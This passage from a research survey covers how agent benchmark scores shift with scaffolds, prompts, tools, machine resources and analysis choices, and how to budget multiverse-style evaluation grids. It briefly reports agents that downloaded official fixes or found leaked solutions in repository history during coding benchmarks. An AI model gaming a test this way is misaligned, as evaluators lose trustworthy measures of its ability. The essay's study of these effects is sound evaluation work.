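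*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how many analyses readers can use. The study showed 48 people analyses by an AI agent and measured how their beliefs changed. People who saw a single extreme result relied on it too heavily and rarely thought of specific alternative analyses themselves. Those who saw several analyses ended up closer to the median of the multiverse but reported more mental effort. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit. This supports showing a few well-chosen alternatives, but it doesn't solve the padding problem. Moving readers towards the median helps only if the median is meaningful, and the median of Del Giudice and Gangestad's padded multiverse was 0.01.

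Together, these replies deal fairly well with broken specifications, because an evaluator can identify those and exclude them for stated reasons. They do less to settle honest disagreements about working specifications, though they let readers see what the disagreement is about and how much the results depend on it.

### ForkSCOPE: finding the choices in completed analyses

All these replies help to judge options that somebody has already thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, September 2026) addresses choices missing from the list. Its system reads completed analyses and works out from the code where they diverged.

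Balaji and colleagues tested ForkSCOPE on the question of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In a 2018 study, 29 teams had analysed the same data and reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Balaji and colleagues took materials from 31 human teams in that project and added 207 analyses that Martin Bertran and colleagues had produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bertran's team had given the AI analysts different personas, from a neutral one to one told to maximise support for the hypothesis. ForkSCOPE needs code, so Balaji and colleagues could use only the 19 human teams that had deposited a script. They also removed three AI analyses that had too little text, which left 204 AI analyses and a total of 223.

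The name stands for segment, canonicalise, organise, plot and evaluate, the stages of the pipeline. Language models do most of the reading, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

1. Segment: a model divides each script into lines that carry out a decision and lines that don't, then links each decision to any mention of it in the written report.
2. Canonicalise: the system merges decisions that do the same thing in different words. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. When in doubt, the system keeps them apart, because a wrong merge would create a false consensus.
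3. Organise: the system groups rival options into "forks", each of which represents one question the analyst had to answer. The test is whether one competent analyst could do both things in the same script. If not, they are rivals. The system also separates options that appear together in two or more analyses.
4. Plot: an interactive viewer displays the forks and links each option to the code behind it. It hides which option would push a result up or down, so that people judge the options on their merits.
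5. Evaluate: checks run throughout the process and pass doubtful cases to the person in charge.

ForkSCOPE found 3,946 individual decisions and reduced them to 777 options at 317 forks. It recovered at least 91% of the 11 decision points that Bertran's team had listed, but 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often had no counterpart on that list. From the text of the reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human analysts'.

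They call 17 of the forks "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and its effective number of options was above 1.5. That number is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i, so an even split between two options gives 2. But the formula counts never reaching the fork as an option. If a quarter of the analyses reach a fork and all of those make the same choice, the result is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6, so the fork qualifies even though they agree. The 1.5 threshold is therefore lenient, and 17 of the 18 forks reached by at least a quarter of the analyses passed it.

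The pivotal forks partly predicted whether an analysis would support the hypothesis, with a cross-validated R² of 0.26 (the share of variation predicted in analyses held back from the fitting). They predicted very little of the variation in effect size on a log scale, with an R² of only 0.03. Both results are only associations, since nobody assigned the choices at random.

The main forks are stable. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same. The total number of forks is less reliable. It ranged from about 281 to 317 when they repeated the fork-building step on identical input. Three of the researchers also checked samples by hand and found that some forks mixed two questions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

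ForkSCOPE helps with missing choices, but it could make padding worse. It records what analysts did, including those told to find support for the hypothesis, and a common option can still be a bad one. Putting all 777 options into a multiverse would repeat the mistake Del Giudice and Gangestad warn about, so the options still need sorting into Types E, N and U.

### Would it work on evaluation code?

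Balaji and colleagues have not tested ForkSCOPE in other domains. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since charting all 223 analyses cost $804 in model use. Scoring code looks like the best place to start, because a script that reads logs, extracts answers, excludes crashed runs and averages the rest is much like the scripts in the football study.

The method would need changes to handle scaffolds. A scaffold often contains both options and a setting that switches between them, so the question would have to be whether one run could do both, rather than whether one script could. The system would need to read the configuration files as well as the code, and it would still miss choices made elsewhere, such as a provider's content filter or how much memory the machine has. Prompts are harder still, because a reader can often tell that two lines of statistical code do the same thing, but it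 takes new runs to find out whether two wordings of an instruction do.

The method also needs many independent set-ups for the same benchmark, with their code, but developers often publish only a score. Evaluators could instead ask AI agents to write a few hundred set-ups, as Bertran's team did with analyses. They should use several models, because set-ups from a single model may all miss the same options.

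## How far scores move: controlled comparisons of scaffolds, prompts and tools

An evaluator choosing which set-ups to run needs to know roughly how much each choice can change the score. Several researchers have measured this by varying one choice while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some found gaps of more than 20 percentage points between scaffolds, while others found no clear difference.

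A gap between two scores means little unless it is larger than run-to-run noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Scores for an unchanged set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model most predictable.

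The gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds needs a larger allowance for chance, because selecting the highest and lowest scores also selects for good and bad luck. Suppose several scaffolds are equally good and each gets one score with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 1.7σ with three scaffolds and 2.7σ with seven. If σ is 1.5 pp, chance alone produces average gaps of about 2.5 and 4 pp.

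### Studies that found large gaps

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that may require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from its first two difficulty levels, with three attempts at each. Starace published the hypotheses in advance and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

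Every model ran in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the baseline, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, uses the tools and checks the answer in three separate roles. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 percentage points. These figures exclude runs in which the client software couldn't read an error code sent by Anthropic's servers. If those runs count as failures, the Planner-Actor-Rater score falls to 70% and the gap halves to 14 points.

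Neither counting these runs as failures nor dropping them is clearly right. Counting them as failures lowers the scaffold's score for a bug in someone else's code. Dropping them may remove some of the harder questions, because Starace traces the fault to runs in which the software had already removed older web addresses from a long history. The fault hit 43 of the 258 Planner-Actor-Rater attempts. The gap would be large in either extreme case, at 31 pp if all 43 would otherwise have succeeded and 14 pp if all would have failed.

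A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. The ReAct agents had a web browser, while the agents in the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools, and that only the other two scaffolds allow a clean comparison. For Opus at Level 2, those two differ by 4 pp if the faulty runs count as failures and by about 1 pp if they don't. Most of the 28 pp difference may therefore come from the tools.

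For the four stronger models, scores on the two scaffolds with matching tools differed by 0 to 11 pp across both levels, counting faulty runs as failures. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, they differed by 23 pp at Level 1 and 20 pp at Level 2. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected this largely because of Opus's gap at Level 2. But that gap depends on including ReAct in the comparison. Between the two scaffolds with matching tools, Haiku's scores vary by far the most, as Starace predicted.

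Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, despite originally planning to leave it on. A scaffold that forces the model to plan might help more when the model can't reason at length first, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 real coding tasks in eight groups of programming languages. Each scaffold ran every task three times with each of three models, for a total of 22,050 attempts. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the lowest-scoring model, success rates ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% across scaffolds, a gap of 24.3 pp. The gap was 10.2 pp for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The paper gives no margins of error, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 pp over 350 tasks and three runs.

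The connection between one scaffold, OpenClaw, and the benchmark made a far larger difference. In a minimal version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format that lists which lines to add and remove. The benchmark software could not apply 69.1% of these patches, and GLM 5.1 solved only 19.3% of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the software produced the patch. The same model then solved 71.2% of the tasks, a 52 pp difference that has little to do with how well it can program.

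Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on performance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures in percentage points, which is probably what Epoch AI meant. Both are the largest differences observed, and Epoch AI's newsletter doesn't compare them with reruns of the same scaffold.

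### Studies that found small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a command-line benchmark. For the same model, scores differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. With one run per task, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Vats and Golev also gave the three scaffolds nearly identical system prompts, which removed one way scaffolds normally differ.

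Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,142. The real difference is probably smaller, because the tokens were counted differently. For OpenCode, they added up all the text sent and received, including text that the provider had cached from earlier turns. For Goose, they had only a total reported by the scaffold. That total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions and history that a scaffold normally resends each turn, so it probably leaves some of this text out.

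Arjmandi (2026) found a similar problem in *Harness or Model?* and withdrew an earlier version's cost comparison because the software had counted cached tokens twice for one of the scaffolds. Arjmandi mainly tested whether a model solves more tasks in its own maker's scaffold than in a neutral one, deepagents. The tests used 80 tasks, with two attempts at each. The tasks were private, so the models could not have seen the solutions on public websites.

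On average, the choice of scaffold made no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 pp lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5 pp), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 pp higher in OpenAI's scaffold (−4.4 to +6.9 pp). Both intervals include effects large enough to matter to most users. The tasks were not a random sample, because Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds and then kept all 24 on which the two systems' results differed. Those 24 made up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original 256.

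The average for Opus hides two opposite results. On 61 tasks from real code repositories, Opus did 9.0 pp worse in Anthropic's scaffold, and on 19 programming-contest tasks it did 23.7 pp better. Weighting each difference by its share of the tasks gives

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25 pp.

When Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, a contrast this large was rare (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi acknowledges choosing this split after seeing the results, which makes it a forking path of the kind Gelman and Loken described. The contrast needs to be tested in a new experiment, especially with only 19 contest tasks.

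The scoring of unfinished runs matters as much. Each attempt had a 20-minute limit, and Opus ran out of time in 32 of 160 attempts with deepagents but only once with Anthropic's scaffold. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 unfinished deepagents attempts passed. In a design document from June, timeouts counted as failures. Under that rule, deepagents would drop from 80 successes to 69, and Anthropic's scaffold, with 78, would lead by about 6 percentage points instead of trailing by 1.25.

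The best evidence for small differences comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), because it repeated many runs with nothing changed. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest (445 scorable tasks).

On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Changing the model flipped 26%. These flips make scores on a small benchmark noisy. If a fraction f of n tasks flips between two runs, and flips in either direction are equally likely, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). With f = 0.13 and n = 45, that is 5.4 pp. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task benchmark would detect a true difference of 13 pp only about half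 the time.

The 445 tasks allow firmer conclusions. Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on four models gave 12 differences, and for eight of them the whole 90% interval lay within 5 pp of zero. This is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a significant difference, because it rules out large differences. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 5 pp of each other on all four models, and averaged over the models they differed by 0.2 pp, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2 pp.

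Repeating the runs also prevented a false finding. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 pp of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 pp below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple tests. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 pp and no longer significant.

In one exception, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 pp below the other two scaffolds on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached the length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code did prompt the model to continue, and only one of its attempts ended this way. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not significant (p = 0.076).

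OpenCode also had the largest lead in the study, 14 pp over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, and it kept this lead in a repeat run. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 pp apart with the same model. Some of the 14 pp lead is probably luck, since it was the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks.

### Scaffold components

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which part makes the difference. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how one scaffold handles a long history. Arjmandi describes the change as shortening the results of older tool calls when the model's context window, the amount of text it can see at once, begins to fill up. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the change raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 (25% to 43%). It also helped three other models without further tuning. With a wide window,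 results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were close with and without the change. So context handling matters when space is short, but a 20,480-token window is far smaller than most current agents have.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu) tested all 32 scaffolds that can be made by switching five components on or off: tools, planning instructions, a working memory, structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.142 to 0.284 with tools and from 0 to 0.099 without.

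Having all the combinations makes it possible to calculate each component's Shapley value, the average change in score from adding it, over every order in which the five could be added. If f(S) is the score with a set of components S, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (4 − |S|)! / 5!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

summing over all sets S that don't contain i. The value was +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Ignoring the signs, tools account for 70% of the total.

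These numbers describe one small model that could take at most four steps. In single runs, adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 0.369 to 0.441. Someone who tuned a scaffold on the 8B model would therefore have made poor choices for the 70B model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations that Liu compared scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components hardly changed the score.

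### Prompts, providers and machines

There is less evidence on prompt wording, especially for agents. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied by as much when identical settings were rerun. GPQA-Diamond also doesn't involve tools or long runs, so a prompt has fewer chances to change what the model does. Seah and colleagues also found no significant effect of rewording prompts in their agent tests, but the intervals were wide.

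How an evaluator accesses a model can matter more. Epoch AI found that some of the many companies offering the same open models returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Its newsletter also reports the developer MiniMax's claim that its model scores 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most providers support. MiniMax has an interest in that result, but an evaluator can check it by running a few tasks through both interfaces.

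The computer the agent works on is another choice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares a Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of memory and processing power. The strictest setting capped resources at the benchmark's recommended amounts, and the most generous had no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

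Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra headroom mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of software, which uses up all the memory under a strict limit. Other models write the mathematics themselves and don't need the software. A strict limit therefore favours approaches that use less memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 percentage points.

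The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which also gives every task an eight-hour time limit. They report that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, so this choice should matter less on the new version.

Mistakes in the benchmark can matter more than any of these settings. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 pp. Zheng and colleagues discovered that agents could find the official solutions to some of their tasks in the project's stored history. Removing that history lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8 pp and that of Qwen 3.6-flash by 2 pp. Including the leaky version would only pad a multiverse analysis, since nobody who knew about the leak would defend using it.

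### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | Agent loop, plus tools in one scaffold | 5 models, 3 scaffolds, 139 questions, 3 attempts | 28 pp for Opus 4.7 at Level 2, or 14 pp if faulty runs count as failures | Baseline had different tools |
| Zheng and colleagues | Scaffold | 3 models, 7 scaffolds, 350 coding tasks, 3 runs | 24, 10 and 10 pp between best and worst | No margins of error |
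| Epoch AI | Scaffold | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% and 15% | Largest differences only, no reruns for comparison |
| Vats and Golev | Scaffold | 2 models, 3 scaffolds, 50 tasks, 1 run | 0–8 pp | Small sample, near-identical system prompts |
| Arjmandi | Maker's scaffold or a neutral one | 2 models, 80 tasks, 2 attempts | −1.25 and +1.25 pp | Wide intervals, unrepresentative tasks |
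| Liu and Han | Scaffold | 7 models on 45 tasks, 4 of them on 445 more, many reruns | 8 of 12 differences within 5 pp on the larger set | Mostly one old benchmark |
| Lewis | Handling of long histories | 169 tasks | 43 or 72 solved in a small window, similar scores in a wide one | Unusually small window |
| Liu | Five components, on or off | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 combinations, 100 questions | Tools account for 70% of the total effect | Small model, at most four steps |
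| Epoch AI | Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, 198 questions | 74–80%, not significant | No agent involved |
| Anthropic | Memory and processing power | Claude, 6 settings, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 pp between extremes | Model not named |

Much of the disagreement arises because the gap between the best and worst scaffolds depends heavily on whether the researcher included a weak one. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the two lowest scores with every model came from GenericAgent and a modified version of it. Without those two, the gap shrinks from 24 to 10 pp for Qwen, from 10 to 4 pp for GLM and from 10 to 6 pp for DeepSeek. The smaller gaps for GLM and DeepSeek are close to what Liu and Han found between popular coding scaffolds. GenericAgent was also the cheapest scaffold with all three models, so someone with little money might still reasonably choose it.

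Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement between studies. Arjmandi's data and Vats and Golev's data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of 7 percentage points, so they don't contradict studies that found moderate gaps. Of the studies that found small differences, only Liu and Han's had enough coding tasks to rule out larger differences, and only for some pairs.

How an evaluator treats failures can also change a result without any new runs. This choice halves Starace's largest gap and determines which scaffold leads in Arjmandi's data. The treatment of cut-off answers and unusable patches can have a similar effect. In Liu and Han's study, 34 of OpenCode's roughly 445 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B (about 8%) ended in a cut-off answer, well above the 1% limit suggested earlier for excluding a scaffold. Applying that limit would have removed the largest gap on the bigger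 set of tasks.

Weaker models seem to depend more on the scaffold. In both Zheng and colleagues' data and Starace's comparison with matching tools, the model with the lowest scores had the largest gap between scaffolds. On Liu and Han's larger set, the largest gaps were 5 and 9 pp for the two Qwen models but only 2 pp for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. This may be partly because very high scores leave less room for differences. The pattern has exceptions, such as Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench.

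Evidence is mixed for another popular explanation, that models perform best in the scaffold they were trained with. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, far more than models without that training. But the expected advantage is hard to find among commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 had no advantage in Claude Code on Liu and Han's hard tasks, and its advantage of about 2 percentage points on the larger set was not significant after correction. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in three other scaffolds than in DeepSeek's own.

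The evidence that task type matters is suggestive at best. The clearest sign is Arjmandi's contrast between repository and contest tasks, but that split was chosen after the fact. Liu and Han tested one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis and again found no scaffold that was consistently better. GAIA's tasks differ from those in the coding benchmarks, but Starace's scaffolds also differed in their tools, so the data can't separate the effect of tasks from that of tools.

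SWE-bench Verified may also make scaffolds look more alike than they are, because a model that remembers a solution may succeed in almost any scaffold. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which created the benchmark, calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". Liu and Han blocked internet access after finding that 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had downloaded the official fix, but models could still use solutions they remembered from training. The small differences they found between scaffolds are therefore stronger evidence about this benchmark than about new, unfamiliar work.

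The cheapest precaution for an evaluator planning a grid is to check the logs for cut-off answers, unusable output, timeouts and crashes before paying to run more scaffolds. If those problems are rare, two well-maintained coding scaffolds will often score within about 5 percentage points of each other, and detecting a difference that small takes hundreds of tasks or many repeated runs. Changing the tools, or using a context window too small for the task, is more likely to produce large differences.

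## Third step: run the grid on a limited budget

Even a small grid takes thousands of agent runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models and has kept three scaffolds, two prompts and two sets of tools, which make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. With 100 tasks and three repeats, the total is

12 specifications × 2 models × 100 tasks × 3 repeats = 7,200 runs.

The cost depends heavily on the tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists a cost of $552.67 for its top entry, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, for five attempts at each of 89 tasks in June 2026. That is $1.24 per run, so 7,200 similar runs would cost about $8,900. Longer tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours per task, at an estimated average of $48.41 per run, which would bring the cost of the grid to about $349,000. The real cost would be lower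 because the estimate ignores the discount providers give on cached text. Average costs per run ranged from $3.71 for Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of models can affect the total more than the number of specifications.

Analysis choices add almost nothing to the budget because they need no new agent runs if the evaluator can regrade the stored runs, as Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows. Three such choices with two options each would turn the 12 specifications into 96.

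Cutting the time limit reduces the cost of the runs, but it creates a different specification because it hurts slow models most. In the data from Li and colleagues, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and only 21% of the solved tasks. With one hour instead of three, however, Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

### Use the same tasks everywhere

The evaluator should run the same tasks in every specification, which costs nothing and makes comparisons much more precise. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the chances of solving task i in two specifications, with n tasks and r repeats. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then

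- [Var(p) + Var(q) + noise] / n if each specification gets its own random sample of tasks
- [Var(p − q) + noise] / n if both get the same tasks

where the noise is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), divided by r. A task that is hard in one set-up is usually hard in another, so Var(p − q) is much smaller than Var(p) + Var(q).

For example, suppose that the chance of success averages 50% in both set-ups, that it varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and that its correlation between set-ups is 0.9. With 100 tasks per set-up and three repeats of each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points if the set-ups are run on different tasks and 3.0 if they are run on the same ones. An evaluator using different tasks would need about four times as many per set-up to get the same precision.

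Pairing helps less when the set-ups make different tasks solvable, as a browser and a command line might. It fails when the tasks change between runs, for example when a live website is updated.

Dropping tasks that always succeed or always fail would save more of the budget. When *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times, 15 of its 32 test cases passed every time and one never passed, so the other 16 produced all the pass–fail variation. However, a task that always succeeds in one scaffold may fail in another. An evaluator who wants a smaller set should choose it using runs from outside the comparison.

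### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design covers a planned part of the grid, chosen so that each option appears equally often, but it mixes some effects together. With three choices, A, B and C, each having two options coded as −1 and +1, an evaluator could run only the four combinations for which A × B × C = +1. In all four, C equals A × B. The difference in score between C's two options is then the effect of C plus the interaction between A and B, and no later analysis can separate them. If A is the scaffold, B the prompt and C the tools, an apparent benefit from a browser might only mean that one of the prompts works better with one of the scaffolds.

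This problem shrinks as the number of choices grows. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) plan to test five extensions to a coding scaffold, including subagents and a to-do list, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The usual way to pick the 16 is to set E = A × B × C × D. Each extension's average effect is then mixed only with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one. Baltes and Treude assume that interactions between three or more extensions are negligible.

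Liu tested all 32 combinations of scaffold components, so the results can be used to check that assumption. A model that adds up five separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores. Including pairwise interactions lowered R² on left-out combinations from 0.87 to 0.75. This is encouraging, but much of the good fit comes from the large effect of tools. Liu also found signs of a three-way interaction involving tools, though its 95% interval was wide (0.004 to 0.352).

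A larger experiment, in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. Agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, and the researchers ran all 432 combinations of five settings on each of four tasks, five times each. With more time, all three model sizes finished more often, but the scores of finished runs rose only for the largest model and fell for the other two. Some of that fall could come from weak runs that finished only because they had more time, but the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every time limit. The four-combination design above could get the direction of such an effect wrong. The 16-combination design would detect this reversal, but not one that also depended on a third setting.

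Running a fraction of the grid also suits claims about averages better than claims about the best or worst set-up. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight of the 16 combinations of four additions to a coding agent. Their results predicted that one of the other eight would do best, so they had to run it separately. Losing even one cell to a crash also upsets the balance needed to estimate the effects separately.

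Evaluators should run every model in every chosen scaffold and make any savings on prompts, tools or other settings. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 benchmark runs of coding agents in which 93 models each appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Some models also work better in particular scaffolds, as the CORE-Bench scores suggested.

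### Random samples of specifications

For a big multiverse, an evaluator can run a random sample of the specifications. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) compares three ways to draw one. Uniform sampling gives every specification the same chance of being drawn. Round-robin sampling goes through the options in turn and draws a random unused specification containing each one, so rare options are not left out. Sketching favours specifications that would most influence a linear model of the results. Because the last two methods draw some specifications more often than others, their results need to be weighted to give a fair estimate of the average.

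Liu and colleagues measured how much of a multiverse each method needed to identify and rank the choices that mattered, and found that it was about 20% on average. In a real multiverse of 2,977 analyses, round-robin sampling needed 9.7% and uniform sampling 16.2%. For mortgage approvals, 46 of 256 analyses were enough to identify the same two influential control variables as the full set.

The working list of choices for agents requires 128 sets of runs. With two models, 100 tasks and three repeats, that is 76,800 runs, which would cost about $95,000 at $1.24 per run. A 20% sample of 26 sets would cost about $19,000.

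Sampling saves little on a small grid. Liu and colleagues required at least three specifications per option, so a 12-specification grid with three scaffolds needs at least nine. Their round-robin sampling and sketching had no advantage when two choices interacted, and could misrank a choice with a rare but powerful option. Agent scores also vary from run to run, which can make an unimportant choice look influential when the sample has only a few specifications.

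A random sample is also a poor way to find extremes. If only one of the 128 set-ups produces the best score, a random sample of 26 misses it 80% of the time. Even if five set-ups produce a high score, the sample misses all five 31% of the time. An evaluator who needs the best score should search for it deliberately.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the results of specifications nobody has run. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, use one to decide what to run next:

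1. Define the space of reasonable choices and the result to measure, then run an initial sample spread evenly over the space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives each untested point a prediction and an uncertainty.
3. Choose the points expected to reduce the total uncertainty most, and run them.
4. Refit the model and repeat until the evidence is clear enough or the money runs out.

With results y from the points already run, the prediction for a new point x and its variance are

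μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) measures how closely the result at x should follow each earlier result, K measures the same for each pair of earlier points, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Points far from all earlier ones have a high v(x).

Bell and colleagues applied this to a dispute about two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Wilson and colleagues had reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beat Adam. Other researchers found that the advantage disappeared when they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both optimizers at 96 combinations of ε and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

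SGD did better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and at the highest rates, though the model's predictions were less certain there. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimizers, and ε explained almost none. Whether SGD was better therefore depended on the learning rate, and the map showed where it was. This is more useful than finding one setting where Adam wins, which would refute the claim that SGD is always better but reveal little about other settings.

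Some agent settings, such as token limits, time limits and memory, are numbers like a learning rate, and nearby values usually give similar scores. Scaffolds have no such order, so the surrogate can estimate how similar two of them are only from their results, and three scaffolds provide little data. A smooth surrogate may also blur or miss a sudden drop in scores, such as one caused by answers being cut off below a certain token limit.

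Bell and colleagues also ran each point only once and assumed that noise was equal at every point. That assumption is doubtful for agents, because Wiedmann and colleagues found less variation in higher-scoring configurations. Bell and colleagues suggest modelling the noise separately, so that researchers could use the surrogate to decide whether to repeat an old point or try a new one. The method is also much more expensive with agents. All the computing for Bell and colleagues' paper cost about $775, while running 96 specifications with two models and 100 tasks would take 19,200 agent runs even without repeats, or about $24,000 at $1.24 per run.

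For the 12-specification grid, the full design is best if the budget allows it. Fractions and samples become worthwhile with dozens of specifications, and a surrogate becomes worthwhile when several of the choices are numerical. With any of these methods, the evaluator should report predicted scores separately from measured ones.

### Repeats and run-to-run noise

With a single run of each specification, an evaluator can't tell a scaffold effect from luck. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of their configurations finished in some repeats but not in others. Even among serious attempts, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variation in scores. They recommend about five repeats. These figures are for single tasks, and averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the noise. Baltes and Treude reviewed 325 coding-agent experiments and found that only 29%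 reported how much repeated sessions varied.

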